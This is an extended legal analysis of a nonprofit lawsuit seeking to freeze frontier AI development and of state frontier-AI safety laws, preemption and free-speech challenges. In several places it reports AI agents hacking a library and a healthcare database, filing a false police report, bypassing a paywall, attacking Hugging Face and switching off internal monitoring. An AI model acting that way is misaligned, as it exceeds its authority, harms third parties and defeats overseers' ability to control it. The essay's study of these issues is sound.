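Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint opens with the attack on Hugging Face and four other incidents. AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Press reports cited in the footnotes attribute the library and healthcare incidents to OpenAI's agents and the other two to Anthropic's. The four incidents differ a lot in seriousness. Anyone willing to pay could presumably have seen the Georgia data, whereas the false report concerned an unsolved murder and could have sent detectives after an innocent person.

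The nonprofits then quote the companies' leaders. In 2015 Sam Altman said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Last year Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Google DeepMind warned in a paper of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg has listed keeping control of superintelligence among his concerns.

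A plaintiff can usually use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and a company will find it awkward to argue that its chief executive was wrong. But some of these quotations are weak evidence. Altman made his remark months before he helped found OpenAI, and Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, years before he ran an AI company. Amodei's estimate is recent, but it covers everything that might go wrong with AI, and he didn't say how much of the risk would come from Anthropic's next model.

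The only statute under which the nonprofits are suing is the UCL. They describe five practices as unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones
- trying to build superintelligence or artificial general intelligence
- releasing advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
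- releasing models that break into other people's computers
- releasing models that their developers could lose control of.

No statute bans the first two by name, so the nonprofits rely on public nuisance. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only after suffering a special injury, but the UCL's unlawful branch might let the nonprofits avoid that rule. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a private company use the UCL to challenge illegal cigarette sales to children, although the criminal statute gave it no right to sue. The nonprofits can argue that the UCL likewise lets them sue over violations of a law they couldn't enforce directly.

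The defendants have a good answer, because the judges in that case distinguished a statute that doesn't mention private suits from one that forbids them. Section 3493 of the Civil Code allows a private suit over a public nuisance if the injury is special, "but not otherwise". A judge could read that phrase as a prohibition that the UCL can't override.

The nonprofits also use the unfair branch, which avoids this problem. They say the companies' conduct offends California's policies of promoting safe frontier AI, preventing public nuisances and protecting computers from unauthorised access, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). They tie the claim to policies already in the state's statutes in case the judge applies the stricter of the two tests for unfairness.

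### Whether the nonprofits lost money or property

Before 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, even if they had lost no money themselves. Some lawyers abused this. The Trevor Law Group, a Beverly Hills firm, sued many car repair shops and restaurants over minor breaches of state rules, then offered to settle for a few thousand dollars each. In November 2004, California voters passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to show an actual injury and a loss of money or property, both suffered "as a result of" the unfair competition.

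This test is hard to meet for an advocacy group that never bought anything from the defendant. It can't rely on its supporters' losses either, because California's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a union could not use the UCL to sue over losses that only its members had suffered.

The same court gave organisations another route in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had a policy of penalising doctors who referred patients outside its network. The association, which represents doctors, said its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy and advising members how to respond. The court held that diverted staff time could count as lost money or property. The association could therefore go to trial, where it would still have to prove its loss.

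Under that ruling, an organisation has to satisfy several conditions:

1. It has a genuine mission that existed before the dispute.
2. The challenged practice threatens that mission.
3. It spent money or paid staff time to respond to the threat.
4. It would have spent that money or time even if it had never planned to sue.

The nonprofits say that responding to the dangers of each company's models has taken resources away from work they had planned, according to Boston 25 News. This claim is probably enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, when the judge assumes that a plaintiff's factual claims are true. Later, the companies can demand time sheets and budgets.

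Each group has a different weakness. The Alliance for Secure AI can easily show that uncontrolled AI threatens its mission, but the companies will ask what it was diverted from, since AI is the reason it exists. Heat Initiative works on children's safety online, so time spent on rogue agents is clearly a diversion, but the group will have to explain how an attack on Hugging Face threatens its work for children. Public Citizen is probably in the best position, because it has campaigned for consumers on many subjects for decades and could point to a particular project it postponed, such as one on drug prices. One plaintiff with standing would probably be enough, because all four want the same order.

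How the staff spent their time also matters. If Public Citizen helped a town library protect its catalogue from AI agents, that work would resemble the medical association's advice to doctors. Collecting executives' quotations for the complaint would count as preparing to sue, which the *Aetna* decision excludes. Publicity for a freeze falls between the two.

The time a group spent must also relate to each defendant it sues. Fifty hours spent on Anthropic's false police report would not give a group standing to sue Meta. The companies could add that the nonprofits have only spent money dealing with the models of 2026, whereas they want to stop models that don't yet exist. The best reply is that old and new models come from one continuing practice of building more capable systems without knowing how to control them, and that this practice has already cost the nonprofits money.

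### What a private plaintiff can win

The legislature made a breach of the UCL easy to prove. A business can be liable without intending any harm, and a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of almost any other law. In return, the remedies are mild. California's courts have refused since 1992 to award damages under the statute, so plaintiffs who want damages must bring claims such as negligence, which are harder to prove. Section 17206 reserves civil penalties, which are meant to punish, for cases that public lawyers bring in the people's name. If private lawyers could collect $2,500 for every violation, the Trevor Law Group would have made far more money from its suits.

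Restitution is available in principle, but only for what a defendant took from the plaintiff. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company sought the commission it would have earned if a rival had not allegedly won a contract through bribery. California's Supreme Court refused because the company had never owned that money. The AI companies have taken nothing from the nonprofits, so the only remedy left is an injunction, which is also the only remedy named in the complaint's title.

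In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the same court confirmed that a private plaintiff with standing can still seek an injunction that mainly benefits the general public, without bringing a class action. If the nonprofits won, they could also seek their legal fees from the companies under a state law on public-interest suits.

Timing is a more serious problem because the nonprofits, according to Athrappully, want an immediate injunction. A private plaintiff who gets an injunction before trial must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong, though the state doesn't have to. Delaying new models at five of the world's largest AI developers for even a few months could cost them billions of dollars, and no advocacy group could guarantee that much. A judge has some discretion over the amount, but a token bond would leave the companies with little protection.

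### Harm that has not happened yet

The companies will say that nobody has died from an AI system that escaped control. In 1994 a California appeals court ruled against property owners near Orange County's airport who feared that jet-fuel tanks beside their land would explode. The owners lost partly because fear of a future accident had not interfered with their use of the property. OpenAI could argue that the nonprofits' suit also rests on fear of a future accident.

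The nonprofits' best reply is that agents have already broken into computers, so they are asking the court to stop a pattern that has started. They can also cite the UCL's coverage of anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. This reply works well for cyberattacks but is much weaker for human extinction, because an attempt to hack a university library shows that an agent exceeded its instructions but is little evidence of whether a later model could kill everyone.

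The nonprofits connect the two by arguing that the companies can't reliably control any of their systems, so the danger grows as the systems become more capable. "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems," they write, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The commentator Pascal Hetzscholdt thinks this confuses imperfect understanding with a lack of control. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), he points out that people use medicines and aircraft that nobody can predict perfectly, because someone can test, limit and monitor them. He is right that the two are different. But the events of July are evidence that OpenAI's monitoring failed as well, and the nonprofits need only persuade a judge that the controls are too weak for the risk.

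The size of the possible harm should also matter. A judge might stop a factory over a 1% chance of destroying a city, but would not normally do so over a 1% chance of a broken window. However, nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is closer to 1% or 0.001%, and the right decision could depend on which it is.

### Five companies and one risk

The incidents that open the complaint involve only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google, Meta and SpaceX can each argue that a competitor's loss of control over its agents is no reason for a judge to stop their work. Meta will find this argument harder to make because it has reported break-ins by its own systems.

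Each company can also argue that an order against it would achieve little. Suppose the court orders all five to stop in January, and a Chinese laboratory and an American start-up reach the next level of capability 18 months later. If their models are just as dangerous, the order will only have delayed the risk.

The nonprofits could answer that the 18-month delay is valuable because researchers could use it to develop better methods of control. They would also rely on the "substantial factor" rule, under which Meta was held liable in New Mexico even though other platforms had contributed to the harm. That rule suits a request for an injunction because the judge doesn't have to divide the blame into percentages, as a judge awarding money might.

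Athrappully reports that the nonprofits also cite a California law that bars AI developers from defending themselves by saying that a system caused harm autonomously. The law removes one obvious defense for what happened at Hugging Face, but developers can still dispute causation in other ways. It also does little for the claims about bioweapons, because a human criminal would carry out the attack.

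### Whether the question belongs to legislators

Even if the nonprofits prove unfair competition, the judge may refuse to grant an injunction, because that remedy is discretionary under the UCL. California's courts have also developed an abstention doctrine that lets a judge decline to act if the order would require the court to do a regulator's job, if the case depends on complex economic policy, or if the order would be too burdensome for the court to supervise and a better remedy exists elsewhere.

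In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), for example, a hospital owner sued an insurer after an intermediary went bankrupt without paying the hospital's bills. The judges abstained because they would otherwise have had to decide how insurers should share financial risk with doctors. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeal court left a dispute over nursing hours in care homes to the state's health department. But another appeal court refused to abstain in a similar dispute in 2012, partly because the legislature had given residents a right to sue.

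The AI companies have a strong case for abstention. A freeze would affect investment, jobs, national security and medical research, and a trial judge in San Francisco has no staff to study these effects. California's legislature has also considered frontier AI, and it chose to require published safety plans and reports of serious incidents rather than ban more capable models.

The nonprofits complain that no other industry may "self-regulate the development of such dangerous products", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. They are broadly right about nuclear power and medicines, but legislators ended self-regulation in those industries, so the comparison helps the companies on this point.

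The cases themselves offer a better reply. The judges in *Alvarado* could abstain because a health department could handle the matter, but no agency licenses frontier models. If the court abstains, the companies will go on deciding for themselves. Abstention also seems less appropriate where the legislature has set a clear rule, as it has by making it a crime to break into other people's computers. This reply could save a claim about agents that hack outside systems, but probably not a claim that nobody may build superintelligence, since no legislature has prohibited it.

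### Free speech

The suit would raise a new version of the dispute over whether a chatbot's answers are speech, because the nonprofits want to stop the companies from making models at all. The companies could argue that software is written expression, as some federal judges have accepted, and that an order against writing it is a prior restraint. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because such orders suppress speech before anyone can hear it.

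The nonprofits would reply that they object to what the systems do. Burglary doesn't become speech because the burglar wrote out his plan, and an order barring AI agents from entering a healthcare database would not depend on the content of any message.

That argument helps the nonprofits but isn't enough, because an injunction must also fit its purpose closely. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about an order restricting protests outside an abortion clinic, the US Supreme Court held that such an order may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. This test is stricter than the one it applies to general laws. A ban on every more capable model would cover a model that had improved only at translating poetry or explaining tax forms. If a judge treats models as speech, the court could reject the ban as too broad.

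### The breadth of the order

The nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying systems more capable than their most advanced ones as of 12 November 2026. They also want it to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research aimed at more capable AI, according to Hetzscholdt.

The term "more capable" is hard to apply. If Google trained a model that was better at chemistry than its predecessor but worse at writing software, experts for the two sides could disagree about whether Google had violated the order. A model that followed instructions more reliably might also count as more capable, so the freeze could block an improvement in safety.

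The starting date creates another problem. By November OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra and cancelled its release for safety reasons. If that model counts as OpenAI's most advanced system on 12 November, the freeze would allow the company to release it. If only public models count, the order would forbid OpenAI to keep developing it, perhaps even to make it safer.

Phil Aroneanu, who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, wants the freeze to last until the technology is under control and Americans "have a say and a stake in its future". A judge could not decide when the companies had met the second condition, because it is a matter for elections.

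In an earlier, more modest private suit, Hawaii resident Tamlyn Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. Hunt explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that the ban would last until OpenAI demonstrated the safety measures it had "itself called for". A judge in San Francisco could likewise hold each defendant to safeguards it has publicly described as necessary, because a company can't easily call its own standard unreasonable.

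The table sets out some other ways to narrow the order, and what the public would lose by each.

| What the nonprofits want | A narrower order | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| No model more capable than those of 12 November | No hacking tests by AI agents until outside engineers have tried to break out of the test environment and failed | Dangers that don't involve hacking, such as help with bioweapons |
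| No AI that directs research into more capable AI | Staff must start every training run, and agents may not alter the tools that monitor them | Staff who approve whatever the AI proposes |
| A freeze with no fixed end | After any break-in, the company must stop that kind of work until it has shown the court the cause and the repair | The first disaster, if there is no smaller incident before it |

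These orders would be easier to enforce and defend on appeal, and the last would legally require the sort of pause that OpenAI has already imposed on itself. But they would disappoint the nonprofits, which sued because they think the whole direction of development is dangerous.

### The companies' response

Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies didn't immediately respond, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Bot Mutiny found no court response from any of the companies by 13 November. News reports mention neither a hearing date nor an attempt to move the case to federal court.

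Moving the case to federal court would be difficult. The nonprofits rely on state law, and defendants generally can't move such a case on the ground that the parties are from different states if one of the defendants is based in the state where the suit was filed. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. Federal court might not help the companies much anyway. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that medical groups couldn't challenge the approval of an abortion drug merely because they had spent money opposing it. If a federal judge found that the nonprofits lacked standing for the same reason, the judge would normally have to send the case back to state court in San Francisco, where *Aetna* applies.

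A settlement could also hurt the companies in a separate antitrust case. AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of breaking competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down together, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If those companies settled with the nonprofits by promising a joint pause, the users could cite the promise as further evidence. A court order after a contested trial would be much safer for the companies, because they would be following the order rather than an agreement with each other.

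Bonta is a stronger plaintiff for most of the narrower orders. He doesn't have to prove he lost money, he posts no bond, and he can seek penalties as well as an injunction. But he has sued only OpenAI, so for now, of the two cases, only the nonprofits' could bind Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX.

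## State laws on frontier AI and federal attempts to override them

California has a statute on the safety of frontier AI, but neither Bonta nor the four nonprofits brought a separate claim under it. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, which gives an attorney general a much clearer duty to enforce than a general ban on unfair practices does. But because these statutes single out AI, they are easier for companies and the federal government to attack.

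### What the three statutes require

California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

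The laws cover catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model providing expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A chatbot that encourages one teenager to hurt himself falls outside this definition, so these laws would add little to the suits over ChatGPT.

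A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it manages the risks of using its models inside the company. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may black out trade secrets and security details in what it publishes.

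The table compares California's law with New York's RAISE Act, as finalized in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and with Illinois's SB 315, enacted as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing with the state from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
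| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency agency and the AG |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ban on releasing an unsafe model | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
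| Who can sue for the penalty | The AG | The AG | The AG |

New York's original RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to PYMNTS. An amendment that became law on 27 March 2026 repealed that version before it took effect (LegiPlex, 2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version follows California's law more closely and sends developers' reports to the new office instead of the attorney general.

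New York and Illinois also forbid a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must give names, addresses, major owners and contact details. Nothing in either law lets the state refuse a statement because it thinks the model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. New York's office can, however, write rules that add reporting requirements, so the state's law could become more demanding without another vote in the legislature.

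All three laws limit the duty to report incidents to four kinds of event. The first two are a loss of control over a model and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), each of which counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour.

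OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face met none of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, there is no sign of $1 billion in damage, and the agents were taking part in a hacking test. The state could reply that a test of hacking isn't a test of deception, but it would need evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI. In October, the company disclosed that agents it used internally could switch monitoring off, which seems closer to meeting the last condition. Even so, the law can fail to cover a serious warning sign, although its main purpose is to reveal such signs.

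### How a safety plan becomes enforceable

A company can withdraw a voluntary safety promise, but SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" that framework, so breaking it is itself a violation. The developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance.

Suppose a developer skips an outside test that its framework promises. Under SB 53, the attorney general needs only the framework and proof that nobody ran the test, whereas a claim under the fraudulent branch of the UCL would require showing that the promise was likely to deceive the public.

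The main weakness is that the company writes the plan. The plan has to cover the ten subjects, but the statute doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. A developer that finds its plan too strict can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It might therefore release a model under the weaker plan before publishing either. An attorney general would probably argue that the published version binds the company until a new one replaces it, but no judge has ruled on this.

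SB 53 also provides only for penalties against a developer that ignores its framework and doesn't mention injunctions. The attorney general could seek an injunction by using the violation as the unlawful act in a UCL claim, because SB 53 leaves other remedies in place. A private plaintiff who had lost money might try the same claim, since the statute reserves the civil penalty for the attorney general but doesn't expressly stop others from seeking an injunction. The developer would argue that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the attorney general alone.

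The attorney general would usually need help from inside the company to prove a violation. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report that the developer has violated its framework, or that there is a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Employees can enforce these protections themselves. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 doesn't protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators, so a researcher who went to them first would have to look for protection in other laws.

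### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required extra safeguards at that level, in case the model deceived people, sabotaged safety research or hid its capabilities, and that it could find no sign OpenAI had put them in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

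OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this autonomy in "proxy evaluations", and that internal experts agreed. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

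Each side has a reasonable point. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect evidence to rule out a danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) promotes the model for "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". But it also emphasises that users can steer the model, and a model can work on a long task while a person guides it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the framework and didn't find it ambiguous.

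SB 53 excuses a false statement that a company made reasonably and in good faith. The exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading might defeat only the false-statement charge. A judge would also have to decide whether OpenAI's safety report clarified its framework or materially changed it. A material change would have required OpenAI to publish the modified framework with a justification.

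The penalty depends on how serious the violation is, and would probably be well below $1 million for an honest mistake. Nolan reported that the total could reach millions, but a judge would have to find several violations. Either amount is small for OpenAI, so a ruling on what its framework required would matter more than the fine.

Bonta's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and it has announced no action over the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The standard is low, as he says, but the dispute also shows how much room a company has to interpret a plan it wrote.

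### Outside testers and protection from lawsuits

An independent tester could have given a judge better evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills meant to make such testers easier to find and trust. SB 813 requires the state to certify "independent verification organisations" by 1 January 2028 (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity (CIO Dive, 2026).

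Investigating AI developers independently is expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator can still reach honest conclusions under those conditions, but a state that relied on them in court would face awkward questions about the investigator's independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described an early version of the bill as setting minimum standards for audits that other state laws require. The bill would therefore matter most if California followed Illinois in making audits compulsory.

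From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can insist that the auditor read them on the premises and take no notes. The developer must then publish a redacted report within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law and its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass every year.

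None of the three frontier AI laws protects a company from other claims. All three describe their duties as "cumulative" and preserve existing rights and remedies. This matters particularly in California, where a business can defeat a UCL claim of unfairness by showing that the legislature expressly permitted its conduct. The state's Supreme Court recognised that defence in a 1999 case about mobile phone sales, but added that failing to prohibit conduct is not the same as permitting it. A developer that met every deadline in SB 53 could therefore still lose a UCL or nuisance case over careless testing.

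The 2025 version of SB 813 could have helped protect developers from liability in civil suits over certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* (2025). Supporters can argue that companies will submit to stricter tests in return for this protection. However, a hospital attacked by a certified model might then recover nothing because a tester had made a mistake. Accounts of the signed version concentrate on who may test models and how the state will certify them. Unless a statute protects developers from liability, a certificate is only evidence that the developer took care, and a judge can weigh it against evidence that it didn't.

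### xAI's free-speech challenge

Supporters of these laws are worried about a suit over training data, because all the laws make companies publish information. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. Musk's company xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025 to block it. The trial judge, Jesus Bernal, denied a preliminary injunction, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

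xAI argues that the law compels it to speak, destroys the value of its trade secrets and is too vague to follow. Rulings on secrecy or vagueness could end AB 2013 while leaving most other disclosure laws alone. The speech argument is more dangerous to SB 53 and its counterparts, and a lot depends on which test the appeal judges choose.

xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which a state must have a compelling reason for its law and use the least restrictive means available. Few laws survive that. Bernal used an intermediate test, according to Transformer. California prefers a more lenient test from *Zauderer* (1985), in which the US Supreme Court let Ohio require a lawyer to state in his advertisements that clients might owe costs if they lost. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells if the requirement is justified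 and not unduly burdensome.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, compares AB 2013 to a food ingredient list. The comparison works well for a statement of where training data came from, but less well for a safety framework, which requires a company to describe how it thinks about disasters that may never happen.

The Ninth Circuit has drawn this distinction before. In 2023 it stopped California from requiring cancer warnings on glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. In 2024 it blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and extremism. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it into a debate about catastrophe. California has a better defence than it had for the glyphosate warning, because SB 53 doesn't require anyone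 to say that a model is dangerous, and a company that considers the risk negligible can publish that conclusion with its reasons.

A ruling from the Ninth Circuit would bind federal courts in California and other western states, but not the courts that would hear challenges to the New York and Illinois laws. Judges there would still read it closely. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which joined the brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but that the consequences could be very large.

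If xAI won broadly, attorneys general could still punish false advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. But they would lose some of the statements they now rely on. Without a duty to publish a framework, a cautious company lawyer would probably advise saying as little about safety as possible.

### The executive order and Colorado

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. In it, he directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to look for ways to override the laws.

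The order doesn't cancel any state law. Federal law displaces state law (preemption) when it comes from the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or a regulation that Congress authorised an agency to make. The president can't create that power by signing an order. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to comply with an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that his instruction didn't bind the state.

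Similarly, the agencies can override state law only within the authority Congress gave them, and Congress has never told either one to set safety rules for frontier models. The task force, like any other plaintiff, has to persuade a judge. Conditions on broadband grants may be more effective, since a state can lose a grant long before a court decides whether the condition was lawful.

In Colorado, a lawsuit led to changes in the state's AI act without a final ruling. The original act required developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the act would force it to redesign its models to express the state's views on fairness and race. It also objected to an exception for AI used to increase diversity, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed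 constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side and argued that the act denied people equal protection of the law.

On 27 April a magistrate judge barred Colorado from taking enforcement action over alleged violations until the court ruled on a preliminary injunction. On 14 May the governor signed a much narrower law, which mainly requires businesses to tell people about automated decisions, explain adverse ones and allow appeals, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). xAI and the Justice Department could reasonably call this a success, although no judge had ruled the original act unconstitutional. Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, had called the original act "really problematic", so the state may have welcomed a reason to rewrite it.

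The same arguments would be weaker against SB 53. It has no exception based on diversity, so there is no obvious provision to challenge on equal protection grounds. It also doesn't require a developer to make its model answer questions in a particular way. The company could still argue that the required reports are compelled speech.

### Rules that affect other states

xAI also accused Colorado of regulating business outside its borders. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and judges have long inferred that states may not discriminate against that commerce even when Congress has passed no law. This inference is known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

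The leading recent case is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), which concerned a voter-approved California ban on selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold in California comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Producers argued that California was in effect setting farming rules for the whole country. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. It held that a state law isn't invalid merely because it affects business elsewhere, and that the main purpose of the constitutional limit on state regulation of interstate commerce is to prevent states from favouring their own firms.

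SB 53 is easy to defend on that basis because it applies the same duties to developers inside and outside California. It also burdens Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all have their headquarters in the state, so it doesn't look like an attempt to protect local companies from outside competition.

A company still has two arguments after *Ross*. The first is that a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Even a neutral law can fail on that ground under an older test that most of the justices kept. The second is that conflicting state rules make it impossible to release one model nationwide. This second argument is hard to make against disclosure laws, because a company can publish one document for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours. It would be more convincing if one state required a model to refuse requests that another state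 required it to answer.

A company can also object to a state law that directly controls business with no connection to the state. New York's act avoids this objection by covering only models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Florida's request to stop OpenAI from developing new models is more open to the objection, because it could cover a model trained in Texas that nobody in Florida would use.

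### What Congress could override

Congress can override state AI laws and has considered doing so. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national law. The table compares these proposals with the December 2025 order. None of them mentions the supervision of charities.

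| Proposal | What it would block | General state law |
|---|---|---|
| House ban, 2025 | Enforcement for ten years of state laws that regulate AI models and systems | Spared, if the law treats AI like comparable technology |
| Executive order, December 2025 | State AI laws that conflict with a future federal policy; the order asks for a bill and overrides nothing itself | No general exception; the planned bill would spare laws on child safety, data centres and a state's own use of AI |
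| White House recommendations, March 2026 | State laws that unduly burden AI, and state regulation of AI development | Spared, including laws on fraud, consumers and children |

Charity supervision would probably survive all three proposals. Charity law applies to charities generally, so an attorney general enforces the same duties against a museum, a hospital and the OpenAI Foundation. Federal law also has no full substitute for it, since the Internal Revenue Service can revoke a charity's tax exemption but doesn't sue directors to make them follow its mission.

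An exception for general law may protect less than its wording suggests. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that burst during surgery. Congress had barred states from adding safety "requirements" for certain medical devices, and the Supreme Court held that ordinary claims for negligence and defective design counted as requirements. An AI bill that barred state "requirements" without an exception for general law could block a nuisance suit as well as SB 53.

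The March recommendations would preserve state consumer-protection law but forbid states to regulate AI development. A suit over a false advertisement could still go ahead, but California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests unreleased models. Bonta would call this an ordinary use of general law, while OpenAI would call it regulation of development. A judge would need clearer wording from Congress to decide which description is right.

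The California memorandum may be less vulnerable to federal preemption than claims under the UCL. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), customers complained that the airline had reduced the value of their frequent-flyer credits. The Supreme Court rejected their claim under Illinois's consumer-fraud law because a federal statute barred states from regulating airline services, but it let their contract claim continue because the airline had made the promise itself. California could argue that OpenAI's commitments were likewise its own. OpenAI might answer that it made them only because an attorney general could have blocked its recapitalization, which makes them look more like regulation than a bargain between private parties.

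The 119th Congress has little time left to pass a preemption bill. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters would then have to start again. A bill also usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a preemption bill would probably have to include enough safety rules or exceptions to win votes from both parties. Its effect on state attorneys general would depend on those rules and exceptions.

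### One national rule or several state rules

The best case for a national rule starts with the way developers release the same model everywhere. If California required something expensive, a company would probably do it in Ohio too, where people had no vote on it. Federal officials also have classified information about foreign AI programmes and cyberattacks that state officials lack, and they can act faster than a court. In June 2026 the federal government used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Faegre Drinker reported. Anthropic disabled both for everyone, saying it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying.

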